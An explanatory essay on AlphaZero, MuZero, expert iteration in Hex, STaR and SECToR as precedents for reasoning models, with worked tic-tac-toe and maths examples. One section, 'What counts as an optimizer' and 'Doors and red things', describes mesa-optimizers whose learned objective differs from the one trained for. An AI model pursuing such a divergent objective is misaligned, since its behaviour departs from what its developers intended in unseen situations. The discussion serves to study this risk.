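# AlphaZero, expert iteration and self-taught reasoning as precedents for reasoning models

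## Policies, value functions, search and inner objectives

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that rates the available moves in a single pass with a search that follows those moves forward and checks where they lead. Training adjusts the network until its ratings resemble the search's choices. Expert iteration is the general name for loops of this kind. Self-taught reasoning applies a related loop to language models, which train on their own written solutions that reached the correct answer. These methods are precedents for today's reasoning models, and they raise the question of whether a network trained to reproduce a search's choices also learns to perform the search, acquires the search's objective, or does both or neither.

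The search in a game program is ordinary code, and anyone can read its scoring rule in a few lines that a programmer wrote. If a neural network acquired an objective, it might differ from the one in the code, and it would be hard to identify from the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network, which nobody wrote.

### One position in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all the parts. Suppose that X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. Two corners and four edges are free. The reward, meaning the score that training uses, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

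A policy is a function from a situation to probabilities over actions. Here it takes the board and returns six probabilities, one for each free square. Corners are good squares in most positions, so a half-trained network might give each free corner 0.35 and each edge 0.075. But on this board, O loses by taking a corner. The move threatens to complete a diagonal, so X has to block in the last corner, which gives X two open lines at once. O can block only one of them. If O takes an edge instead, X again has to block, but sound play from there leads to a draw.

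A value function estimates the expected reward from a given situation, which depends on who will be making the moves. If play is sound after this turn, the half-trained policy's expected reward is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7, although a better player of O would get 0 from the same board.

A tree search finds the better move by trying things out. It lays out the possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and carries the results back to the move at the top. Trying everything is feasible in tic-tac-toe and hopeless in Go, so AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which spends its effort unevenly. Each run starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average evaluation that the move has earned so far. The other is a bonus, large where the policy gives a high probability, which shrinks as the visits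 pile up. In the example the first runs go into the corners, because the policy favours them. They come back with losses, the corners' averages sink towards −1, and later runs go to the edges. After 100 runs the tally might look like this:

| O's move | Policy before the search | Reward with sound play | Share of the search's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two corners | 0.35 | −1 | 0.04 |
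| Each of the four edges | 0.075 | 0 | 0.23 |

The shares in the last column also form a policy, and a much better one, with an expected reward of −0.08. A policy improvement operator is any procedure that takes a policy and returns better choices than the policy makes alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues apply the term to MCTS in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their paper on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero.

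In Go, a run of the search rarely reaches the end of the game. It stops at a position new to the tree and uses the network's value estimate in place of the result. The search therefore maximizes an objective that comes partly from written rules, which determine who has won a finished game, and partly from a learned value function, which scores unfinished ones.

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower or larger process. In the example, the training step takes the board as input and the search's six shares as the target, and it changes the network's weights so that the network's own six probabilities move towards them. Nothing in that target mentions three in a row. The network gets the search's conclusion without the lines of play behind it. (AlphaZero's network has a second target as well, the eventual winner, and that is where its value function comes from.)

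After enough of these steps, the network puts its probability on the edges without searching a tree. This is amortized search, in which the program searches during training and afterwards uses the results without repeating the search. Two different networks could fit that description and give the same answer on this board. One might have learned a rule to take an edge when the opponent has opposite corners and it has the centre. The other might work out the fork in its layers each time.

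A network could also memorize tic-tac-toe, which has only a few thousand positions, but chess has far too many for that. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine built around search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict those estimates from the board and the move alone. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction.

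The largest version, with 270 million parameters, plays fast online games against humans at grandmaster level. It solves 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle boards had appeared in training. Stockfish solves 99.8% under the time limit used to produce the training data. The model therefore copies Stockfish imperfectly, but it did learn something general about Stockfish's evaluations. The scores do not show whether what it learned includes a search.

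### Reasoning models

A language model is a policy too. The situation is the text so far, the actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to each. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earned reward, for instance by ending in the correct answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that all major general-purpose models now go through such training. This training usually has no separate tree search for the model to copy, so any exploring the model does happens in the text it writes or inside the network.

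### What counts as an optimizer

Whether a network has inherited a search or an objective depends on how those terms are defined. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Most of the debate uses this definition.

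"Risks from Learned Optimization" contrasts optimizers with bottle caps. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but no part of it compares ways of doing so. Its designer made that comparison, so the cap is a product of optimization but not an optimizer. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal workings, and good results alone do not show that it is one.

MCTS meets the definition because it searches through lines of play and ranks them by an explicit score. The training algorithm also meets it, because it searches through possible network weights. The distilled network is harder to classify. If its weights amount to the rule about opposite corners, then it is like the bottle cap, which was well designed by a search but does no searching itself.

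The definition leaves some cases unclear. Ruoss and colleagues describe their chess player as working without explicit search, yet it scores about thirty legal moves and picks the highest-scoring one, which, read literally, is a very short search. But that comparison happens in code outside the network, so it is not evidence about what the weights compute. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. They assume that a system with an internal search will have a coherent objective, but leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

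They call the criterion by which training selects a model the base objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this is the expected reward. In the distillation step above, it is strictly speaking agreement with the search, which is not quite the same as winning.

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer ("mesa" was coined to mean the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole model, not to a smaller agent inside it, and applies only if training, rather than a programmer, produced the search. AlphaZero's MCTS is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote it. A network can contain a search, as in TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent whose designers built one into its architecture. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training might produce a search without anyone intending it, wherever searching is a useful way to solve the task.

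The mesa-objective is the objective that a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. Nobody specifies it, and it is whatever training found that scored well. The behavioral objective is the objective a system appears to pursue, judged only by what it does. Everything has a behavioral objective, including the bottle cap, but saying that the bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap is not useful.

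These terms allow some definite answers to the opening question for the tic-tac-toe network. The network might look ahead for forks and rank the outcomes by the chance of winning, in which case it has learned both the search and the objective. It might look ahead but rank outcomes by something that was only correlated with winning during training, such as the number of lines still open to O. It would then be a mesa-optimizer with a different objective from the search it learned from. It might estimate the chance of winning well but not use that estimate in a search. Or it might have learned only patterns, each tied to a move.

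### Doors and red things

A mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, even though training selects for the base objective, because training tests a model only in the situations it contains. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and further training in those mazes favours neither.

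The agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. This maze is off-distribution, meaning unlike the situations seen in training. The agent may go to a blue door, as its designers intended. Or it may cross the maze just as skilfully but stop at a red object, in which case its competence has carried over to the new maze but the intended objective has not.

The experiment separates two objectives, but it does not show how the agent pursues either one. An agent that goes to red objects might plan a route to the nearest one, or it might have a reflex that turns it towards red. Its behavioral objective is the same in both cases, but only the planner has a mesa-objective. The distinction matters because a planner can reach the wrong target by routes that no one saw in training, while an agent with only a reflex is more likely to get stuck behind a wall.

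### Elo, probes and interventions

Much of the evidence from games is in Elo points, which rate players by their results against one another. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player has about a 75% chance of winning. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) uses the same arithmetic to show that AlphaZero's 64–36 margin over Stockfish is only about 100 points. Ratings from different pools of opponents are not directly comparable. For example, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2895 against humans on the chess site Lichess and 2299 against bots there.

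Playing strength describes behavior, so studying a network's internal structure requires other tools. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output, to predict some fact, such as whether X is about to have a fork. Linear probes can work because networks seem to encode at least some concepts as directions in the space of activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the success of linear probes as support for this hypothesis. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) stresses that a probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but not that the network relies on it.

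A causal intervention addresses that limit. Experimenters change the activations, for example by deleting the direction that a probe found, and observe how the output changes. According to *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), they usually compare the result with that of a random change to the same activations, because almost any damage makes a network somewhat worse.

In the tic-tac-toe network, a probe might find a direction in the activations that predicts the coming fork. If deleting that direction made the policy choose corners again, while deleting random directions did not, the network must have been using the information. It could still have recognized the fork from the pattern of pieces, without looking ahead.

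## How AlphaZero and expert iteration train a policy to imitate search

AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) has the same training loop as AlphaZero. It starts from random play, with the rules of Go but no human games. It plays against itself, choosing every move by tree search, then retrains its network on those games and uses it to guide the searches in the next ones.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

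The network takes a position s, the seven positions before it and the colour to play, and returns a pair (p, v). The policy p gives a probability for each of the board's 361 points and for passing. The value v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. Both outputs come from one stack of layers that splits only near the end. Silver and colleagues also tried two separate networks, which predicted moves slightly better but made the program about 600 Elo points weaker.

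Each branch of the search tree represents a move a from a position s and stores three numbers: the prior P(s, a), or the network's probability for the move; the visit count N(s, a); and the average evaluation Q(s, a). The tree grows through repeated simulations, each running from the root (the current position) to a leaf and back.

On the way down, a simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U, where U is the bonus from the tic-tac-toe search:

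U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose a position has only two moves. The network gives the first a prior of 0.7 and the second 0.3, but positions after the first move always evaluate to −0.2 and those after the second to +0.4. With c = 1.25, once each move has one visit, Q + U is −0.2 + 0.62 = 0.42 for the first move and 0.4 + 0.27 = 0.67 for the second. The next two simulations therefore go to the second move. The first move's bonus grows during these simulations because √N(s) rises while the move's own count stays the same. The first move's total is then 0.68 and the second's is 0.59, so the search visits the first move again. After 10 simulations the counts are 3 and 7, and after 100 they are 13 and 87.

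When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The output p gives the priors for the moves from there, and v is the position's evaluation. If the game is already over, the program scores the position by the rules instead. The versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol also evaluated new positions by playing fast games from them to the end and recording who won, but AlphaGo Zero uses only v for positions where the game isn't over.

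The program then carries the evaluation back up to the root. Each branch on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the mean of all the evaluations made below it.

After the last simulation, the search converts the visit counts at the root into search probabilities π. Each π(a) is proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where τ is a "temperature". With τ = 1, the probabilities are the shares of visits, 0.13 and 0.87 in the example. With τ = 0.5, they are 0.02 and 0.98, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero keeps τ at 1 for the first 30 moves, so that the games differ from one another, and close to 0 after that.

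### The training step

At the end of a game the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position in the game then yields a training example (s, π, z), and the program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, summed over the moves. In the two-move example, it starts at 1.09 and falls to its minimum, 0.39, when p equals π. The third term penalizes large weights to prevent overfitting. Its c is a small constant unrelated to the c in U.

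The result of the game does not appear in the policy's loss term. After a loss, training still pulls p towards π in every position the loser faced, including the one where it made the losing move. The result affects the policy indirectly. It corrects v, which changes Q in later searches, and those searches produce different visit counts. Training v also shifts p somewhat, because the two outputs share layers. The method therefore depends heavily on v. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are sufficiently accurate.

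A search can also be too short to teach the network much. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that short searches which mostly repeat the network's initial preference may produce many positions but little new information about the policy. In the two-move example, a search that stopped after two simulations would have visited each move once, giving no information about how often to prefer the second. A move with a very low prior might get no visits, however good it is. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the root during self-play, with a weight of 25%.

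The parts of the loop have different origins, which matters for any later argument about where the objective is.

| Part of AlphaGo Zero | Origin |
|---|---|
| Result z of a finished game | Rules of Go |
| Legal moves, and the positions they lead to | Rules of Go |
| Move probabilities p and value v | Training |
| Q + U, the averaging, and the step from visit counts to π | Code that people wrote |

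### Strength with and without the search

In its first full run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) per move. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, yet the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. Both networks learned by imitation, but the self-taught one imitated a search that got stronger whenever the network inside it did, whereas the quality of the human games was fixed. In a DeepMind website post titled *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as learning from "the strongest player in the world: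 AlphaGo itself".

The second run lasted 40 days, used a network about twice as deep and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move. They entered both the complete program and the raw network, which plays the move with the highest p without searching.

| Program | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
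| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | No | 3,055 |

The raw network, which chooses a move in a single pass, is rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, a program from two years earlier that ran its search on 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion. The network may or may not do some looking ahead within its layers. It is rated 2,130 points below the complete program, which, taken literally, means it would win about one game in 200,000.

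*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports the same pattern in a game small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero played optimally with its search and considerably worse without it. The network's two outputs could also contradict each other. In one position, the policy p picked a winning move while the value estimate v predicted a loss. The training loss doesn't force p and v to agree because they have separate targets.

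### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero extended the loop to chess and shogi with few changes, which are listed in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Chess games can end in a draw, so v estimates the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, instead of the probability of winning. A Go position stays equivalent when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this to multiply its training data. Chess lacks that symmetry, and AlphaZero does not use it to add training data.

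AlphaZero's self-play routine is also simpler than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far and replaced that network only when a newer one beat it in more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero skips this test and always plays with its latest weights. It runs 800 simulations per move during training, and it played 44 million games to learn chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go.

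AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish in a 100-game match, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues credit the network, which concentrates the search on promising lines, and suggest that the averaging in the backup step also helps. Stockfish's search assumes the best reply at each level, so a single badly wrong evaluation can propagate to the root. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel such errors.

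*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which does not use the game's rules inside its search. The program learns three functions. The first turns an observation, such as a board or a screen, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third computes p and v from any hidden state. The search then runs much as in AlphaZero, except that it steps between hidden states instead of between positions.

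MuZero's training unrolls the learned model for five steps along the moves actually played and reduces the errors in the predicted policy, value and reward at each step. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the real board, so the model can leave out whatever does not help those three predictions. The rules still determine the result of the actual game and the legal moves at the root. The search procedure is also still hand-written, but deeper in the tree it relies entirely on learned estimates, even for positions where the game would already be over.

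MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games, where search mattered less than in Go. Scores rose a little with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. The raw policy did well without search, which they took as a sign that it "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". They also suspect that the learned model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. If so, that could also explain why search helped less.

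### Expert iteration in Hex

The general form of the loop got its name from a separate project. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed it independently of DeepMind for Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a hexagonal grid and each tries to connect two opposite edges. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. One round of expert iteration goes as follows:

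1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and returns a target, for instance the move it would choose.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to these targets.
4. The new apprentice goes into the expert, where it guides the searches of the next round.

The first three steps are ordinary imitation learning from a fixed teacher, and the fourth improves the teacher. AlphaGo Zero is a case of expert iteration with MCTS as the expert, although its training positions come from games the expert plays. It used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the Hex program.

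Anthony and colleagues first tested imitation alone on a 9 × 9 board. Their expert was a plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move and no network, which evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They trained an apprentice on 100,000 of its searches, then added three more batches of the same size from positions the apprentice had reached. The final apprentice, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the MCTS it had learned from. This is well within chance of the 81 wins expected from an even match, so the apprentice had roughly matched the MCTS but not clearly surpassed it.

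Then they used the apprentice to guide the search, adding a bonus to the selection rule in proportion to the apprentice's probability for each move. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search. Running the network halved the search's speed, but this slowdown was small next to the gain, because a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original.

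The Hex apprentice equalled an earlier search that had run without its guidance, whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw network falls 2,130 points short of a search that uses that same network. The two results are therefore consistent, and the Hex apprentice would presumably also have lost badly had it played the search it guided. Over a longer run, later apprentices comfortably outperformed experts from earlier in training, but each improvement in the policy also strengthens the search it guides, so the current search stays ahead.

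How much search adds to the raw network depends on the game and on the stage of training. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) measured the gain from 800 simulations of MCTS in Hex. In one training run on the 9 × 9 board, the gain was 481 Elo points near the start, 244 about halfway and 171 at the end. For a fully trained AlphaZero-style network, it was 123 points on that board and 269 on the larger 13 × 13 board. Each figure comes from a separate tournament with its own scale, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a policy can learn more of what search adds when the game is smaller.

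In the main experiment in the 2019 paper, the expert searches without a tree. It plays out continuations from the current position and, after each one, adjusts a temporary copy of part of the network to make moves with good outcomes more probable. It keeps no record of individual positions beyond the first. Training then fits the permanent network to the expert's choices, as before. The resulting program beat MoHex 2.0, the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273. Expert iteration therefore needs a procedure that reliably improves on the policy, but that procedure doesn't have to use a tree.

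The 2017 experiments also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that uses no search and directly raises the probability of moves that lead to reward. Both started from the same imitation-trained network. Expert iteration learned stronger policies faster, and its results varied little over five runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute the stability to the search, which covers several replies to each move it recommends, so its plans are not tailored to one opponent. With 10,000 search iterations per move on each side, their finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009.

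### Why visit counts make better targets than chosen moves

The simplest way to imitate a search is to train on the move it chose. In an earlier Atari experiment that Anthony and colleagues discuss, a network trained this way still played much worse than the search after 800,000 examples. AlphaGo Zero and the Hex program instead train on the share of the search's visits that each move received.

Anthony and colleagues compared chosen-move targets with visit-count targets on the same 100,000 searches. The two networks predicted the search's choice almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for chosen-move targets and 47.7% for visit-count targets. But the network trained on visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger (±13). Each network always played its most probable move in this test, so the advantage did not come from one playing more randomly.

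The likely reason is that the two networks made different mistakes. Suppose a search visits one move 5,100 times and another 4,900 times because they are about equally good. In another position, it visits one move 9,900 times and the other 100 times because the second move loses. A chosen-move target is 1 for the more visited move and 0 for the other in both positions, so a network that puts 0.9 on the wrong move has a loss of 2.30 in each. With visit-count targets, the same mistake raises the loss above its minimum by 0.53 in the close position and by 2.2 in the clear one. Because the network's accuracy is limited, training on visit counts favours accuracy in positions where the choice of move matters.

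In expert iteration, visit counts are also a better target than the chosen move alone because the network's probabilities will guide later searches, which may need to reconsider moves that the current search rejected. Visit counts preserve the difference between the second-best move and a blunder, which is lost when the target is only the chosen move.

### What the visit counts maximize

The selection rule Q + U looks like something that an engineer tuned until it worked, and to a large extent it was. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that it nevertheless comes close to solving a well-defined problem. The problem is to choose probabilities y for the moves at a position so as to maximize

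Σ y(a) q(a) − λ × KL(p, y).

The sum is the expected value of a move drawn from y, according to the search's average evaluations q. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/y(a)), which measures how far y has moved from the network's policy p. It is 0 when the two are equal and grows without limit as y takes all the probability away from a move that p allows. A term of this kind is called a regularizer, and the weight λ is the price of moving away from p. For AlphaZero's selection rule,

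λ = c√N / (A + N),

where N is the number of simulations and A the number of moves. The price falls roughly as 1/√N, so a long search can depart further from the network's policy than a short one.

The best y is exactly y(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-move example, the priors are 0.7 and 0.3 and the values are −0.2 and +0.4. With 100 simulations and c = 1.25, which is also MuZero's main exploration constant, λ is 12.5/102, or about 0.12, and α is 0.4424. The first move then gets probability 0.13 and the second 0.87, which match the 13 and 87 visits from following the selection rule one simulation at a time.

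Moving from the network's policy to this one raises the expected value from −0.02 to 0.32, at a penalty of 0.10. Putting 99% on the second move would raise it further, to 0.39, but the penalty would be 0.32, which more than cancels the gain. The balance changes with the length of the search:

| Simulations | λ | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (network alone) | – | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
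| 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 800 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

(If someone reversed the signs of both values, the same formula would give the first move 0.95 after 100 simulations.)

The proof shows why visit counts come so close to the optimum. If the counts are treated as continuous, each simulation goes to the move whose extra visit would raise the objective fastest, and that move never already has more than its optimal share of visits. If the optimum were fixed, the shares would stay within (A − 1)/(A + N) of it, about 0.01 in the example. In a real search the optimum shifts, because q changes as the tree grows and λ changes with every simulation, so the visit counts only approximate it.

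The approximation is poor with few simulations. Five visits, for example, can only produce probabilities that are multiples of one fifth. A good line that the search finds late needs many more visits before the counts reflect it, and a move with no visits gets no improved estimate. Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with 5 simulations per move, their version learned faster and ended with much higher scores, mainly because the network had better training targets. The two versions performed similarly with 50 simulations.

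The result also connects AlphaZero to reinforcement learning without search. Several such methods, including MPO, also raise a policy's expected value while a penalty keeps the new policy near the old one. In this view, tree search is a way of estimating q, the value of each action. Methods without search estimate these values from past experience or from a trained network, whereas AlphaZero computes new estimates for the current position by looking ahead.

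## How language models are trained on their own successful reasoning

School maths problems usually have known answers, and self-taught reasoning relies on a short program to check whether a model's answer matches the known one. The rules of Go similarly determine who has won, but they also list the legal moves, which a program can use to build a search tree. A maths problem has no equivalent list of legal next sentences.

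### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described the original method, whose name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that show some reasoning before the answer. They call the written reasoning a rationale. One round goes as follows:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
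2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the solution if they match.
3. On each question it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer shown as a hint. The program keeps the new solution if it ends in that answer.
4. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, makes the model more likely to write the kept solutions. The training examples leave out the hints, as if the model had needed none.
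5. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original pretrained model, to avoid overfitting, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hint, a question that the model never solves would add nothing to the training data, and the loop would stall because the model would get no help with the questions it finds hardest. The hint gives the model the correct answer, and working towards a known answer is easier than finding it. In one of the worked examples with a hint, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct among five options. The rationale that follows is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart fits best.

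The loop can favour better methods even though it never evaluates the reasoning itself. Suppose a model uses method A on 70% of the problems of some type and solves 20% of those, and uses method B on the other 30% and solves 80% of those. Its overall accuracy is 38%. Among the solutions that pass the check, 37% use method A and 63% use method B. If the fine-tuned model copies those proportions and is no better at either method, its accuracy rises to 58%, and after another round to 72%. Sampling followed by a filter is therefore a policy improvement operator, at least when the model already uses the better method some of the time.

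Zelikman and colleagues were inspired by expert iteration and noted two differences. The "expert" in STaR is fixed, because it is only a comparison with the answer key, and STaR trains no separate value function. A better model solves more of the training questions but doesn't improve the check, whereas in Hex a better apprentice made the expert's search stronger.

### STaR as a policy gradient

Policy gradient methods sample attempts from a policy and use the rewards to estimate which change in the weights would raise the expected reward fastest. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates such a method. Let x be a question and y its known answer. The model writes a rationale r and an answer ŷ, and the reward R is 1 if ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. The expected reward, summed over the questions, is

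J = Σ E[R].

Each expectation is a sum over all the solutions that the model could write, with each solution's reward multiplied by its probability p. Only p depends on the weights. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the result is again an expectation, and samples can estimate it:

∇J = Σ E[R × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)].

The term ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) is the change in the weights that makes this solution more probable, the same change that fine-tuning on it would make. Multiplying by R leaves the term unchanged when the answer is right and sets it to zero when the answer is wrong, which has the same effect as the filter in step 2.

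STaR departs from the exact gradient in a few ways. The model always writes its most probable next token instead of sampling, which makes the estimate less noisy but biases which rationales it explores. Training also takes many steps on one batch of solutions, although the formula requires fresh solutions after every weight update. The solutions from step 3 come from a model that was given the answer, so their distribution differs from the one in the formula.

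Unlike AlphaZero, STaR uses the final result directly to select which attempts the model learns to copy. Its base objective is close to the share of correct answers, so the quality of the reasoning matters only as far as it affects that share.

### Results and limits of STaR

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, which contains five-option questions about everyday life, and on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems.

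| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J with STaR, no hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-J with STaR | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 73.0% | – |

GPT-3 is about 30 times as large as GPT-J, so on CommonsenseQA the written reasoning made up for most of the difference in size. The GSM8K scores are now only of historical interest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model scores 93.0% on GSM8K before any training specifically for reasoning.

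The third test was adding numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J initially got under 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with hints raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy across all lengths reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. Without hints, the model mostly had to master one length before it made progress on the next. Hints mattered much less on GSM8K, where they supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems.

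The main weakness is that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Guessing gets about 20% of five-option questions and half of yes-or-no questions right. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that merely mentioned the topic or asserted that the question implied the answer. When they sampled more randomly to collect more solutions, they got more correct answers with bad reasoning, and in the addition task the written steps became nonsense. However, when 20 crowdworkers compared rationales for questions the model answered correctly both before and after STaR, they were 30% more likely to prefer the later ones. That test was small and preliminary, but it suggests that the training did more than teach the model to guess better.

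The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve this way, even on addition. STaR also discards every failed solution that a hint does not correct. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a successor, V-STaR, that also uses the failures to train a verifier that judges solutions. Another successor, Quiet-STaR, trains a model to generate short rationales as it predicts each token of ordinary text.

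### SECToR

A model trained with STaR has to write out its reasoning every time it answers, whereas AlphaZero's network learns to give the search's conclusion in one pass. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) applied the second approach to language models. They hypothesized that writing out steps improves a language model's policy as MCTS improves a game program's. If so, training the model to give the improved answers directly should produce a better starting point for the next round. They named the method SECToR and tested it on addition.

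The model, a version of ByT5 with 582 million parameters, could barely add at first. A script supplied examples of "fast" addition, in which the model writes the sum at once, and "slow" addition, in which it writes one step of the method taught in school. For 141 + 123, a slow step adds the last digits to get 4, records 4 as the last digit of the answer, and leaves 14 + 12. After training on the script's examples, which went up to 6 digits, the model could do a slow step on 7-digit numbers almost perfectly, but its fast answers for 7-digit numbers were still mostly wrong.

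SECToR turns that gap into training data. The model uses one or more slow steps to reduce a 7-digit sum to a shorter one, which it has already learned to answer directly. This gives the answer to the 7-digit sum, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce that answer without the steps. The model also trains on its own slow steps for 7-digit numbers. The loop then moves on to 8 digits, with no more examples from the script.

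When there are no correct answers to check a model's reasoning against, mistakes can enter the training data, and the next model learns them and adds more. Zhang and Parkes call this error avalanching and use two checks to guard against it.

The first is a vote. The model takes one slow step and answers what remains, then takes a second step and answers again, until it has five answers to the original sum. The most common answer wins. If each answer were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the five would be right 99% of the time. But the answers share written steps, so they are not independent. An error in any of the first three steps carries into at least three of the five answers.

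The second check uses the fact that a + b equals b + a. The model solves both versions separately, and SECToR discards the problem if the results differ. A mistake gets through only if both versions give the same wrong sum. In the 582-million-parameter model, slow steps with this check but no vote did about as well as slow steps with both, so this check seems to account for much of the benefit. In a smaller model, the vote also helped.

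The loop ran for 22 rounds, from 7 digits to 28, and failed at 29. The final model can still add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy, without writing any steps. It gets 88% of 30-digit sums right, 52% of 32-digit sums, and none with 35 or more digits. The smaller model, with 300 million parameters, started from examples of up to 8 digits and reached 24 digits.

The training loop has the same structure as AlphaZero's. Zhang and Parkes also compare the five-step limit to AlphaZero's search, which stops early and uses its network to evaluate the rest of the game.

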